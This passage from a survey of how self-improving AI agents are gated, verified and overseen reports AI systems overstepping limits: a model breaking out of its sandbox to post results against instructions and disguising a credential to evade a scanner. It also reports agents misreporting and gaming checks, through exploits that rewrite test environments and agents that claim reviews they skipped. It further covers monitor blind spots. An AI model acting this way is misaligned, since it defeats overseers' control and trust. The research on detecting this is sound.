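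Weber and Taneja warn that a low correction rate may mean that the agent is competent or that the reviewer has stopped checking carefully. Suppose the invoice skill makes mistakes on 10% of runs, and a tired reviewer catches one in five of those mistakes. The correction rate is then 2%, the same as for a healthy skill with a perfect reviewer. If the reviewer's attention is fading, the rate falls from one window to the next, so the skill appears to be improving, and the same reviewer may then authorise its promotion. At the highest level, the person steps in only for exceptions, so the correction rate becomes an even poorer signal for demotion.

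As a remedy, *Making Agents More Consistent* (Weber and Taneja, 2026) recommends seeded checks, which plant known errors to see whether the reviewer catches them. Many are needed, because a reviewer who catches all 20 planted errors could still be missing up to 14% of errors, at 95% confidence. The paper also recommends tracking how long each reviewer takes, how often they reject a change and how often they open the evidence. If a reviewer approves changes in seconds, never opens the evidence and rejects nothing for three months, the system stops admitting changes unattended for that type of work.

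The Digital Apprentice's pilot did not promote or demote any skills, so it did not test the promotion rule. It measured whether learning the professional's methods improved the agent's answers, and whether a change of technique could restore their quality when requests moved to a new topic. After the move, the average score from a language-model judge fell from 0.957 to 0.930, and combining several drafts brought it back to 0.957. Each of the pilot's two parts used 40 to 60 prompts.

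### What a clean record shows

If a component fails independently with probability p on each run, the chance that it completes n runs without a failure is (1 − p)^n. After n runs without a failure, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is the value of p that makes this chance 5%. A component with a higher failure rate would have less than a 5% chance of producing this record.

| Runs without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Chance that a component failing on 10% of runs does this well | Chance that a component failing on 2% of runs does this well |
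|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% | 34.9% | 81.7% |
| 50 | 5.8% | 0.5% | 36.4% |
| 149 | 2.0% | under 0.1% | 4.9% |
| 299 | 1.0% | under 0.1% | 0.2% |

Ten clean runs can't rule out a component that fails a quarter of the time. *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* (Taneja and Weber, 2026) criticises the common rule of "ten clean approvals" for this reason and proposes deriving the number of runs from the failure rate an operator will accept. By the formula above, an operator who accepts a 10% failure rate needs 29 clean runs, and one who accepts 2% needs 149. *ANI-Gamut* (2026), a benchmark for agents that operate computer networks, similarly calls for a few hundred runs without damage before anyone claims a damage rate below 1%.

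Requiring a long clean record also keeps out good components. The healthy invoice skill, which fails on 2% of runs, has only a 36% chance of completing 50 without a failure and almost no chance of completing 299. A rule can allow some failures if it requires more runs. *CORE-RL* (2026), a method for evaluating software trained by trial and error, gives the number of runs needed to show with 90% confidence that a failure rate is below 5%: 45 with no failures, 77 with one, 105 with two or 132 with three.

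Malik's criteria count successful runs but don't specify whether they must be consecutive. If failures are allowed in between, the upper bounds on the failure rate are higher than those in the table. Ten successes and one failure give an upper bound of 36%, and 50 successes and one failure give 9%.

A clean streak is even weaker evidence if the designer simply waits for one to occur. A skill that fails on 10% of runs will produce ten clean runs in a row after about 19 runs on average. One that fails on 5% will produce 50 in a row after about 240 runs, which a platform that handles tens of thousands of incidents a month can reach quickly for a common fault. The bounds in the table hold only if the designer chose in advance which runs to count. PACE's running score avoids this problem in testing, and a track record would need a similar method.

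Some systems estimate a part's reliability without calculating a bound on it. *From Memory to Skills* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) adds one success and one failure to a skill's record before calculating its success rate. A skill with ten successes in ten runs then scores about 92%, the same as one with 109 successes in 118 runs. But the first skill could be failing up to 26% of the time, compared with up to about 13% for the second. The paper also requires a minimum number of uses before a skill becomes fully active, so how much this difference matters depends on how high the designer sets that minimum.

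Even a component that meets a 1% bound on its failure rate per run could fail ten times in a thousand runs. If a person approved every change while the component built up its record, the record reflects the performance of both. Once changes no longer need approval, mistakes the person would have stopped can take effect.

### When other evidence makes up for a short record

Malik's criteria include more than run counts, and the other evidence can matter more than the 50 runs when the step is to fixed code. Code without a model in it can always give the same output for the same input. If the inputs fall into a few known types, engineers can test each type and read every branch of the logic. A correct result will then stay correct until the environment changes, and the engineers know much more than a bound of 5.8% suggests.

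The other criteria help less when they draw on the same runs as the record. Malik's system generates its tests from successful runs, so ten runs on one type of device produce tests only for that type. Malik acknowledges that the system can promote a pattern too early if it has seen too few examples. The requirement for a consistent sequence of actions has a similar weakness, because an agent can follow the same steps ten times and get the same wrong answer each time.

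Weber and Taneja measured this weakness in a system that turns repeated database questions into scripts. A small language model decides whether a script fits a question and fills in the details. On 40 rephrased questions, it used a script for 39 and got one wrong. That question was how many product-category support tickets had been resolved. The model searched for a category called "product-category" instead of "product", so the script returned 0 instead of 19. On 80 further questions written to be hard to match, the model used a script for 50 and got 13 wrong.

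Weber and Taneja's main check compares the steps a script takes with those of the agent it replaces. This check could not have caught 11 of the 13 errors, because it records which tools the script calls but not the values it passes to them. Reading the script would not have revealed the support-ticket error either, because the script was correct and the value it received was wrong. Weber and Taneja also note that a fixed script repeats its errors exactly, so its consistency is not evidence that it is correct.

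For the invoice skill, 50 clean runs together with tests on every supplier's layout would be strong evidence, at least until a supplier changed its layout. Fifty clean runs on invoices from three suppliers would be much weaker evidence, even if the skill had followed the same steps every time.

### Withdrawing a whole model

A developer can also withdraw a whole model. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) reports that the company paused internal access to a model that could work alone for very long periods. The company's existing evaluations had missed how persistently the model would try to get around obstacles. In one task, the model had instructions to post its results only to Slack, a workplace messaging service, but the public benchmark it was working on took submissions through GitHub, a code-sharing site. The model spent an hour finding a weakness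 in its sandbox and then submitted its results through GitHub. In another, a scanner blocked the model's attempt to use an access credential, so the model split the credential into two disguised pieces and rejoined them while the program ran.

During the pause, OpenAI built new tests from the incidents and trained the model to remember instructions better over long tasks. It also added a monitor that reviews the whole sequence of actions and can halt a session. When OpenAI replayed a small set of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and the company judged everything they missed to be low severity. It then restored limited access. Several weeks later, it reported that it had seen no serious case of the model getting around the safeguards.

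OpenAI concludes that "no fixed evaluation suite can anticipate every behavior", and the case is good evidence for that. It is weaker evidence for automatic demotion, because the company, not an automatic rule, paused access. OpenAI does not report how many tasks the model ran or how often it misbehaved, so outsiders can't calculate its failure rate before or after the pause.

The pause also couldn't reverse what the model had already done. OpenAI quickly closed the GitHub submission, but other participants had seen it, and several later record-setting entries cited it. Revealing a training technique did little harm, but a leaked password would have been just as hard to take back.

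## The case for limiting which changes an agent may make unattended

A strict gate and a fast demotion rule both let the agent propose any kind of change. Wang and Qi would first restrict the kinds of change it can make. If a verifier's verdicts are unrelated to quality, a higher pass mark lets through fewer candidates but not better ones. If nobody can undo a change, one wrong verdict is permanent, and demotion has no earlier version to restore. On this view, a developer should choose thresholds only after deciding which changes can go live unattended.

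Some designers limit unattended changes by type of component. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) rates the risk as medium when an agent writes new skills, high when it edits its own system prompt, and very high when it updates its weights. In *EvoAgent* (2026), an agent can only propose changes to its skills, while its weights, the code of its tools and the improvement procedure stay fixed. In *AskALCF* (2026), a support system for users of a supercomputing centre, human reviewers decide on every change that reaches production.

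Wang and Qi classify a change by how reliable its verifier is and how easily someone can undo the change, and they define a measurement for each.

### Measuring the verifier and the undo

Verifier strength is the agreement between a verifier and a trusted reference when both mark the same runs as pass or fail. Wang and Qi calculate it with the Matthews correlation coefficient:

```
σ = (a × d − b × c) / √( (a+b) × (a+c) × (b+d) × (c+d) )

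a = good runs passed      b = bad runs passed
c = good runs failed      d = bad runs failed
```

Perfect agreement gives a strength of 1. In one test on 80 runs of an airline agent, a language-model judge passed 30 of the 38 good runs and 4 of the 42 bad ones, so its strength was 0.70. A useless verifier can still have high accuracy. If 90 of 100 runs are good, a verifier that passes everything is right 90% of the time, but its strength is 0.

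Recoverability has three parts. Re-approval (g) is 0 if someone kept the old version, because undoing the change only requires restoring it. If the old version is gone, g is 1, and a newly written undo has to pass the same verifier that approved the mistake. Restoration fidelity (ρ) is the share of a fixed set of tasks that have the same outcome after the undo as before the change. Blast radius (β) is the share of those tasks whose outcome differs while the change is in use, and no undo can reduce it. Results vary from run to run, so Wang and Qi run the unchanged agent twice and count only differences beyond that variation.

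Their rule lets a change go live without a person only if g is 0 and the verifier's measured strength reaches a set minimum. If either measurement is missing, the platform holds the change for a person and records what is missing, separately from changes that failed their tests. On Wang and Qi's own platform, the rule sorts changes as follows:

| Change | How to undo it | State of the verifier | Decision |
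|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt, tool definition or skill | Write back the saved version | Measured and strong enough | Can go live unattended |
| Weights, with the old version saved | Switch back to the old version | A learned judge that can fail silently | A person must approve |
| Weights, with no old version saved | Write a new undo and get it approved | Any | A person must approve |
| Filter on training data | Not stated | No workable verifier | Switched off |

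The platform can undo a weight update as easily as a prompt edit. A person has to approve weight updates only because their verifier is weak, so a better verifier could make them automatic. *Self-Upgrading Embodied Agents* (2026) describes a household agent that edits one layer of its own weights. Over thousands of held-out episodes, the edited agent completed more tasks in fewer steps, although an edit held up at only one of four model sizes, 27 billion parameters. A ranking by depth would put this edit in the most dangerous class. Wang and Qi's rule could allow it if someone had saved the original weights and measured the verifier. The rule could also hold back a one-line prompt edit that lacked these safeguards.

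Saving old versions can be part of the system's design. In *The Log is the Agent* (2026), every change to an agent's rules or behaviour becomes an entry in a log. An operator can replay a run as it was before the change, or branch from that point and compare the results. The paper presents this as a possible foundation but does not test it on a self-improving agent.

### A gate that ignored half its instructions

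Wang and Qi insist on measuring verifiers because one of their own gates had a fault that produced no error. Before the platform trains a model further, it collects recorded runs into a training set. A language-model judge scores the set's diversity from 0 to 1, and the platform rejects sets that score too low. The judge's instructions were to reward sets that drew on many different tasks and penalise sets dominated by a few, and its input included a numerical measure of the imbalance.

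Wang and Qi tested the gate in 172 settings with 10 runs each, varying the judge model, the prompt, the number of tasks, the imbalance and the agent. In the deployed setting, the gate returned 0.250 in all 40 runs, across every level of imbalance. The score stayed the same after they deleted every mention of imbalance from the prompt. Of 37 configurations, 9 gave the same score at all four levels of imbalance. All nine used the smallest of three judge models, but so did 33 of the 37 configurations, so that count alone doesn't show that the model was the cause. Better evidence comes from a comparison on identical inputs, in which both larger judges changed their scores with the imbalance.

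The fault appeared and disappeared with small changes in the set-up, so a gate that works in one configuration may fail in another. When the training set drew on six tasks instead of three, the deployed judge's average score correctly fell from 0.94 to 0.37 as the imbalance grew. For a different agent, the judge responded to imbalance when there were three tasks but not when there were four, five or eight.

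A new prompt fixed the fault by telling the judge to give at most 0.10 if one task supplied more than half the examples. The score stayed within that limit in all 30 runs, compared with none of 30 under the original wording. Wang and Qi recommend testing any such gate by deleting the property it should measure and seeing whether the score changes, which took them 40 calls. They also recommend confirming that the settings in each request take effect. Three of theirs did not, including a required output format that the company's own software silently dropped.

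They treat the failed gate as a verifier of strength zero, which overstates the problem. The gate still responded to the number of tasks, and they had no reference verdicts to calculate its strength from. But it had lost one of its two criteria without any error message, which is reason enough to test a gate before relying on it.

### Tests on an airline agent

Wang and Qi ran controlled tests on τ²-bench (tau-squared bench), a benchmark in which agents serve simulated customers by using tools and a database. They used 30 airline tasks for developing changes and another 20 for testing, and had different verifiers score the same test runs.

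| Verifier | Strength | Bad runs passed | Good runs failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language-model judge | 0.70 | 10% | 21% |
| Comparison with a reference list of actions | 0.67 | 21% | 12% |
| Pass everything | 0 | 100% | 0% |

The judge and the action list have almost the same strength, but the action list passed twice the share of bad runs. Wang and Qi suggest a separate limit on this error because only passing a bad run can let a worse agent through. The test was too small to confirm the difference. All four bad runs that the judge passed came from a single task, and the 95% interval for the judge's strength runs from 0.36 to 1.00. Showing that a judge passes no more than 5% of bad runs would take about 59 separate failed tasks, all judged correctly.

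Wang and Qi then weakened the reference verifier by flipping its verdicts at random, and used it to choose among eight candidates. As the verifier's strength fell from 1 to 0, the average loss from choosing a worse candidate rose from 0 to 6.7 percentage points. This trend could easily be due to chance, and confirming it would take about 220 test tasks. A second set of tasks, from retail, showed no trend. The minimum strength a verifier needs is also unclear. Losses began at a strength of 0.41 when the gate averaged 60 runs per candidate, 0.56 with 30 runs and 0.49 with 15. It is plausible that a weak verifier picks worse changes, but the experiment gives little support for this.

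The evidence on recoverability is stronger. Restoring a saved prompt brought the agent's behaviour back to within the noise, as expected, since the prompt was identical. In another test, Wang and Qi hid the old prompt and had a language model write a reversal. Task outcomes after each of its three attempts matched the original ones 8 to 23 percentage points less often than those from a repeat run of the original agent. The gate rejected all three attempts, which on a live system with no saved prompt would have left the unwanted change in place.

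Three promoted changes altered the outcomes of 17% of tasks beyond what noise would explain. Twenty outcomes went from pass to fail and 18 from fail to pass, so the average score barely moved. These results show a gap in the rule, which does not limit how far a change's effects can spread. A prompt edit that makes an agent issue wrong refunds has a g of 0 because the old prompt still exists, but the money may be gone. Wang and Qi say that the platform must track such effects where the agent calls its tools. They tested only prompt edits and derived their decisions on tools, skills and weights from the definitions.

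### Why no automatic gate can be perfect

Developers can't remove the need for limits by building a perfect verifier, because none exists if agents can be arbitrary programs. Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) prove this in *The Self-Improvement Problem*. They show that any automatic gate that always finishes and answers accept or reject must make at least one of two errors: accepting a change that isn't a real improvement, or rejecting one that is.

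The proof builds a candidate that defeats the gate. Suppose the incumbent prints 0, and an improvement is any program that prints 1. The candidate runs the gate on its own code and does the opposite of what the verdict implies:

```
if the gate accepts this program:  print 0
if the gate rejects this program:  print 1
```

If the gate accepts the candidate, the candidate prints 0 and is no improvement. If the gate rejects it, the candidate prints 1, so the gate has rejected an improvement. Kleene's recursion theorem guarantees that a program can refer to its own code in this way.

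Finding just one improvement in a list of proposals is an easier task, but it runs into the same obstacle. The list can contain one candidate that prints 0 only if the search selects it, followed by copies of the incumbent. Random verdicts with a bounded error rate do not help. Hiding the gate's code makes the bad candidate harder to construct, but it still exists.

Limits on testing restore a guarantee. Suppose the gate considers a fixed number of proposals, runs each for at most T steps, and counts only answers produced in that time. It can then check every proposal and accept one only if its score within the limit is higher than the incumbent's. The trick of running the gate inside a candidate no longer works, because the gate takes more than T steps, so the candidate can't finish in time and scores 0. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) also limits evaluation to a fixed number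 of steps, to get around Rice's theorem, a related result that no general procedure can decide such questions about what programs do.

The restored guarantee covers only the measured score. Moser and colleagues describe a program that answers all its tasks correctly but too slowly for the time limit. With ten tasks, its measured score is 0 and its true score is 10. Each update makes the program answer one task fast enough to count but stop answering another. After five updates, the measured score has risen to 5 and the true score has fallen to 5, even though the gate assessed the measured score correctly every time. Moser and colleagues recommend occasionally testing with a longer time limit, which would reveal the loss.

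*Grounded Scaling* (Ding and Wang, 2026) bounds the gap between measured and true reward. If rewards lie between −C and C, and ε is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the verifier's distribution of outcomes and the true one, the gap is at most C√(2ε). Adding test cases reduces noise but doesn't reduce this gap. With C = 1 and ε = 0.02, the bound is 0.2. The measured reward could then be 0.2 too high for the candidate and 0.2 too low for the incumbent, so only a measured gain above 0.4 would guarantee a real one.

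The theorem supports limits on unattended change mainly by ruling out a universal verifier, so developers have to restrict the kinds of change, the length of the tests or the guarantee they claim. It does not show that agents cannot improve or that tests are useless. Its bad candidate is a worst case, and either guarantee is easy to get alone, since a gate that rejects everything never accepts a bad change. PACE and REUSE use finite tests, so their main weaknesses are noise and whatever the tests leave out, and the theorem measures neither. The theorem doesn't cover gates that consult a person, but it gives no reason to think the person will judge better.

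### When the evidence no longer applies

A verifier's measured strength can also go out of date. Wang and Qi treat it as unmeasured once the judge's model, prompt or settings change. Shajari applies the same idea to all the evidence behind an agent's permissions, and distinguishes whether evidence is valid from whether it still applies. Suppose a company accepts test results for its invoice-matching skill until they are 90 days old. If a supplier changes its invoice layout on day 10, the results are still authentic and in date, but they no longer apply to that supplier's invoices.

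Self-improvement can cause the same problem. In Shajari's example, an evaluation of version 17 of an agent's harness remains valid after the agent moves to version 18, but may not apply to version 18. The system therefore reassesses the agent's authority using only evidence that is both valid and applicable, within a limit that a person has set. Until new tests are done, it can restrict the agent to a sandbox, to making recommendations or to actions that a person approves. It can also keep only the permissions whose evidence still applies, or all of them if the original evidence explicitly covered this kind of change.

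This approach works only if the system notices the change and knows which evidence relied on the old conditions. Shajari acknowledges that detecting unknown changes and filling in missing dependencies remain research problems. If an invoice layout changed without notice, the skill would keep its permissions until its results got worse.

*Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?* (Zhang and Zhang, 2026) adds a limit that doesn't depend on interpreting evidence. When a user grants a permission, the grant lists the kinds of change to the agent under which it stays valid and sets a ceiling on the agent's effects, such as which files it may alter. Any other kind of change suspends the grant, even if the agent's next action is harmless. Below the ceiling, the agent's authority can shrink at any time but grow only with specified evidence. No record of success can raise the ceiling, partly because test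 results and task histories often come from the same session that would gain authority, and in some systems the agent wrote the tests itself.

A coding agent may also need new authority even when none of its components has changed. Once it moves from editing code to publishing it, its actions have consequences that the original permission may not have covered. Zhang and Zhang prove that an agent's protected effects stay within the ceilings users have set, as long as a monitor outside the agent's control checks every relevant action and never underestimates its effects. The proof does not show that an action within those ceilings is wise or what the user wanted.

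### When approval becomes a formality

Critics object that human approval is slow and can become a habit. Wang and Qi themselves say that repairing agents by hand does not scale with the number of agents a platform hosts. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of problems with how agents handle files and finds that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, users had approved every action automatically, some of them to avoid hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31, the approval prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the files. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue or pressure to deliver, so they are weak evidence for giving an agent more freedom.

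Most of this evidence is about approving single actions, which can come hundreds of times a session. Changes to an agent are much rarer. Nakajima's loop put only 14 changes into use over five runs, and Wang and Qi's rule would require human review only for changes without a saved old version or a strong, measured verifier. Designs that require a person to review every promotion, such as the Digital Apprentice, put more strain on their reviewers.

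Developers can also test the reviewers. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) points out that if approval is a formality, the agent has more autonomy in practice than its policy states. It recommends much the same checks on reviewers as Weber and Taneja, including planted errors that the system blocks before they take effect. Wang and Qi's rule requires a measured strength for an automatic verifier but accepts a person's approval without measuring how well that person catches errors.

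Better approval prompts can also help. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) describes systems that offer more than "allow" and "deny", such as a warning, a stronger identity check or a way to approve with comments. *Let the Agent Do It?* suggests the prompt should show whether the user can undo the action.

None of these remedies lets a reviewer read a change to millions of weights the way they can read a new line in a system prompt. Under Wang and Qi's rule, people therefore review the changes they are least able to inspect, and the test results they see may come from the same verifier that was too weak to approve the change alone. A reviewer can still ask for new tests, check that someone has saved the old weights, or limit the update to a small trial. If the reviewer does none of these, requiring approval delays the update but adds little protection.

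## Whether the verifier is independent of the agent it checks

A strict gate, an automatic demotion rule and a limit on unattended changes all rely on a verifier's verdicts. Wang and Qi measure how often those verdicts are right on one set of runs, but that figure is no longer reliable if the agent can later edit the tests or learn what they reward. Verifiers are often independent of the agent in some ways but not others, so a developer has to check each kind of independence separately.

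| Question | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| Who writes the tests? | The agent's misunderstanding of the task ends up in both its work and its tests |
| Who can edit the tests? | The agent makes them easier or overwrites their results |
| What feedback does the agent get? | The agent fits its next candidate to the test set |
| Do the agent and the verifier share a model, training data or evidence? | Both make the same mistake, so the verifier passes it |
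| Who keeps the run records? | The agent reports a success it did not have |

If the invoice agent wrongly believes that every supplier writes dates with the day first, its tests will contain only such dates, and its faulty code will pass. *Who Verifies the Builder?* (2026), which concerns software written by agents, adds that an agent with a correct understanding may still test only the behaviours it had in mind. A later change can then break the untested ones without failing a test.

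An agent with write access to the test environment can defeat even tests that someone else wrote. *Veritas* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) describes an exploit that scored 100% on three coding benchmarks without solving a single task. The benchmarks ran their tests in a container that the agent or its code could modify, and relied on the output. Similarly, if the judge changes along with the agent, a higher score may only reflect a different standard. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026) suggests scoring the same saved versions of the agent with both the old and the new judge. This makes the scores comparable, but only an outside reference can show whether either judge is right.

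An agent's own account of its work is poor evidence too. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites an experiment in which coding agents skipped files they had been asked to review in 68% of runs. In 80% of those runs, they claimed a complete review or did not disclose the gap. Veritas, which generates verifiers automatically, instructs them to trust the database over the agent's messages, because an agent can write that it has cancelled a booking without cancelling it.

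### When two checks miss the same faults

Adding a second check helps only if it catches faults that the first one misses. Suppose two checks each miss 10% of faulty candidates. If their misses are independent, both miss 1%. If they fail on the same cases, both miss 10%, and the second check adds nothing. In general, the result depends on the correlation r between their misses:

```
share missed by both = m² + r × m × (1 − m)

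m = 10%:   r = 0    →   1.0%
           r = 0.1  →   1.9%
           r = 0.5  →   5.5%
           r = 1    →  10.0%
```

Even a correlation of 0.1 between two checks' misses nearly doubles the number of faults that get past both, compared with independent checks. Two checks that examine different things can do better than independent ones, because each may catch exactly the faults the other misses.

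Language models tend to share errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that pairs of models often give the same wrong answer, and do so more often when both are accurate. One pair from different companies, with no publicly known connection, agreed on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, while the best single model was right 90.5% of the time. If 15 models were each right 80% of the time and made independent errors, the majority would be right on more than 99% of questions.

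A common precaution is to have the same model check the work in a fresh session, without the reasoning that led to the answer. *Who Verifies the Builder?* leaves open whether this is enough. *Verification Mirage* (2026) suggests that it isn't, at least for questions about medical images. Six models judged wrong answers in a fresh context without knowing which model had written them, and they were still more likely to accept their own.

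*Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots* (2026) points out that a strong agent's mistakes are subtle, so a different, weaker model may miss them even if it shares none of the agent's biases. But the models capable enough to judge a strong agent's work are also the most likely to share its errors.

A verifier can catch more errors if it has its own evidence than if it rereads the agent's. *FinVeriQA* (2026) tested a system that answers financial questions from retrieved documents, and replaced the correct values in those documents with wrong ones. When all the evidence was corrupted and nothing checked the answers, every answer was wrong and unflagged. A check that read the same corrupted evidence reduced the share of wrong, unflagged answers to 65%, and one with independent information about where the figures came from reduced it to 23%.

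### When the agent writes its own tests

*Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* (2026) studied ten agents and found that they attempted verification after 99.5% of complete solutions. The errors they reported were real 93% of the time, but many wrong solutions still passed verification.

*Self-Authored Verification Is Unreliable in Heuristic Self-Improving Agents* (Guo, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when an agent repeatedly rewrites both a program and its tests. Seven models wrote programs to play five Atari games. Each run started with a weak program and lasted ten rounds. A hidden evaluation then scored the final program under altered game dynamics, such as actions that sometimes repeated.

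All 35 final programs scored at least 0.70 out of 1 on the agents' own tests, yet 15 did worse than random play in the hidden evaluation. Six of those were in Pong, where random play scores −20.7 and the lowest possible score is −21, so they are weak evidence. The other nine are stronger evidence. For example, GPT-5.5's Seaquest program got full marks on the agent's own tests but scored 0 in the hidden evaluation, while random play scores 68.

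The experiment shows that self-assigned scores can be badly wrong after deployment, but not how much of the error comes from letting the agent write the tests. The hidden evaluation used conditions that the agent had not seen, so tests written by someone else under the original conditions might also have produced scores that were too high.

Guo and colleagues report that weaker agents often overwrite a useful strategy while their easy tests still pass. They find that stronger agents are more stable but still misjudge performance when conditions change. The evidence for greater stability is mixed. In one comparison on Breakout, GPT-5.5 finished the run 9.5 points below its best score, a larger drop than two of the three other models had.

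### What SEAL changes

Guo and colleagues propose the Sealed Exogenous Acceptance Loop (SEAL) as a remedy. The agent keeps its own tests for debugging, but they no longer decide what goes into use. A fixed audit runs the candidate and the incumbent on hidden cases and rejects the candidate if it scores clearly worse. After a rejection, the system keeps both the old program and the old tests. The agent learns only whether the audit accepted the candidate, much like the decision-only feedback in REUSE. Unlike REUSE, SEAL doesn't require an improvement and gives no statistical guarantee.

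On Breakout, SEAL finished above the unprotected loop for all six models tested. Two rules for improving the agent's own tests each left four of the six models worse off than with no protection. One rule prevented the agent from visibly weakening its tests, and the other required the program to beat a trivial baseline.

Those runs did not give every method the same number of proposals, so Guo and colleagues also ran a smaller comparison that did. The table gives the averages for four models.

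| Gate | Final Breakout score | Loss from the run's best score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.7 | 6.9 |
| The agent's own tests, with the incumbent kept after a rejection | 13.9 | 0.5 |
| SEAL | 15.4 | 0.4 |

A gate that relied on the agent's own tests achieved about four-fifths of SEAL's gain, so most of the benefit in this comparison came from keeping a good incumbent. The independent audit added 1.5 points. In the larger experiment, the audit's advantage over the self-test gate was much greater, but the unequal number of proposals makes that difference hard to interpret.

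Hiding the audit's scores from agents may also help. When the researchers showed agents the numerical score after a rejection, the average result fell for five of six models and stayed the same for the sixth. The largest fall was from 35.1 to 12.7, but its size is very uncertain because there were only three runs per model and the higher figure had a spread of 26 points on either side.

Guo and colleagues also derive a limit for any gate that uses only evidence visible to the agent:

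```
false rejection rate + false acceptance rate ≥ 1 − TV
```

TV, the total variation distance, measures how different that evidence looks for good and bad candidates. It is 0 if the evidence looks the same for both and 1 if it separates them perfectly. At a TV of 0.2, at least one of the two error rates must be 40% or more, however the gate uses the evidence. A better rule therefore can't replace missing evidence, and an outside audit helps only if it supplies some of it. The formula doesn't show that an agent's own tests always have a TV as low as 0.2.

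### Checks that stay silent after deployment

*Blind to What They Can Fix* (Cao, Deng and Kersting, 2026) describes the same limit in monitors. Agents wrote programs that run without calling a model at each step, as well as runtime checks to flag problems. They improved the programs until the programs scored well. The researchers then changed the environment and counted a failure if a program kept less than half its original performance. A check missed the failure if it raised an alarm in fewer than five of ten runs.

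For comparison, a general monitor learned the normal ranges of many recorded quantities from 20 ordinary runs of each program and raised an alarm when a run went outside those ranges. The table pools all the programs whose authors wrote checks under the standard instructions.

| Task | Failures | Missed by the program's own checks (95% interval) | Missed by the general monitor | 95% interval for the difference, in points |
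|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seaquest, an arcade game | 201 | 63% (40 to 83) | 2% | 38 to 82 |
| Kangaroo, an arcade game | 26 | 50% (8 to 100) | 19% | −6 to 73 |
| Adding and removing computer servers | 107 | 64% (44 to 83) | 5% | 39 to 79 |
| AppWorld, daily reports from app data | 415 | 84% (73 to 93) | 60% | −8 to 59 |

The general monitor, which had reference runs that the programs' own checks lacked, was clearly better on two of the four tasks. But it often reacted to harmless changes. On the first three tasks, it raised alarms in more than half of the cases where a program by Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, still worked. On a fifth task, the survival game Craftax, Codex's own checks caught all eight failures, while the general monitor raised alarms on 68% of normal days.

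Missed failures mattered because the agents could usually have repaired them. Codex fixed 69 of 77 unreported failures in Seaquest when the researchers called it back without saying what had changed. In simulated ten-day deployments, Seaquest programs with their own checks kept 46% of their normal value, compared with 81% under the general monitor. Replacing Codex with a perfect repairer while keeping the programs' own checks added only one percentage point.

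A correct check can miss a failure when the event it tests stops happening. In Seaquest, a program steered a submarine to rescue divers, and its check confirmed that touching a diver added one to the number on board. When the researchers made the divers swim away, the submarine never touched one again. The check had nothing to test, so it raised no alarm while rescues fell to zero.

When the author is a capable model, what the checks cover can matter more than who writes them. Cao and colleagues asked for separate Seaquest monitors after the program was finished. Monitors written by the program's original author missed 27% of failures, and those written by a fresh session of the same model missed 33%. Telling Codex in advance that only its checks could call it back reduced the share of failures it missed from 69% to 6% in Seaquest (95% interval 0 to 21) and from 95% to 0% in AppWorld (0 to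 37). The new Seaquest programs checked that rescues kept happening. Given the same instruction, three open models still missed 84% to 100% of AppWorld failures.

That result contradicted the researchers' forecast that the informed Codex checks would miss at least 30% of failures in Seaquest and half in AppWorld. Of the 120 predictions they registered in advance, 69 held, 36 failed, 14 were undetermined and one held for four of five models. They had also predicted that the general monitor would miss at most 10% of Seaquest failures. Its first version missed 42% (28 to 56) and its second 20% (10 to 32), so the researchers could learn from earlier failures when they made the version in the table.

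Many of the undetermined results came from tests that produced too few failures. The plan required 20, but Craftax produced 15 in one design and 9 in another. In AppWorld, the first definition of failure produced none and the second produced only 18 for Codex. After seeing those results, the researchers chose a third definition, registered it and tested 16 new Codex programs. The programs' checks missed 95% of 112 failures. This replication makes the AppWorld result more credible than it would be from the first study alone.

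### Skeptic's admission service

Reproducing a result independently can confirm a shared mistake, even though it is a common test of whether the result is real. Sun, Deng and colleagues (2026) describe a case in *Skeptic*, a system for robots that build up a shared library of skills. A worker's program failed to place a bottle in a basket in all 15 of its development runs, and the worker concluded that the placement was impossible. A separate verifier, running on the same model, followed the worker's description, failed as well and judged the conclusion sound. The conclusion entered the library, and the worker on the next task cited it and failed in all 50 test runs. Other runs of the experiment completed the original task up to 100% of the time.

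Skeptic admits a skill to the library only if the verifier reproduces it and the program it came from also succeeded in at least 8 of 15 development runs. A separate admission service calculates the success rate from the run records and reads the verifier's verdict. Workers can read the library but not write to it, and they can't edit the service or the software that logs the runs. The shared model can still lead the verifier to a wrong verdict, but the success requirement keeps out false claims of impossibility from programs that never worked.

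The researchers tested this condition with and without an event log, which shows the worker the physical result of each action. The table gives success rates on 60 simulated tasks. Final success includes a second attempt at tasks that went badly the first time.

| Version | First-attempt success | Final success |
|---|---|---|
| Reproduction only | 61.3% | 70.1% |
| Reproduction and recorded success | 54.0% | 81.3% |
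| Reproduction and event log | 72.2% | 80.8% |
| All three | 80.2% | 86.9% |

The added condition raised final success by 11.2 points without the event log and by 6.1 points with it. These gains are promising but uncertain, because two runs of the original system differed by 13 points. The result without the log, 81.3%, was still higher than both of those runs.

It is also unclear how the condition helps. Without the log, it hardly reduced the number of tasks that workers falsely claimed were impossible (16, compared with an average of 19.5), but 18 tasks recovered on the second attempt, compared with 7 under the original system. A cleaner library could explain the additional recoveries. However, the researchers' audit recorded no task closed because of a claim inherited through the library, so the bottle case may not be typical.

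Eight successes in 15 runs is not strong evidence that a program is good. A program that works 40% of the time has a 21% chance of succeeding at least eight times in 15 runs, and a worker that tries several versions has several chances. The condition is better suited to rejecting lessons from programs that rarely work than to certifying good ones.

### How to tell whether a verifier is independent enough

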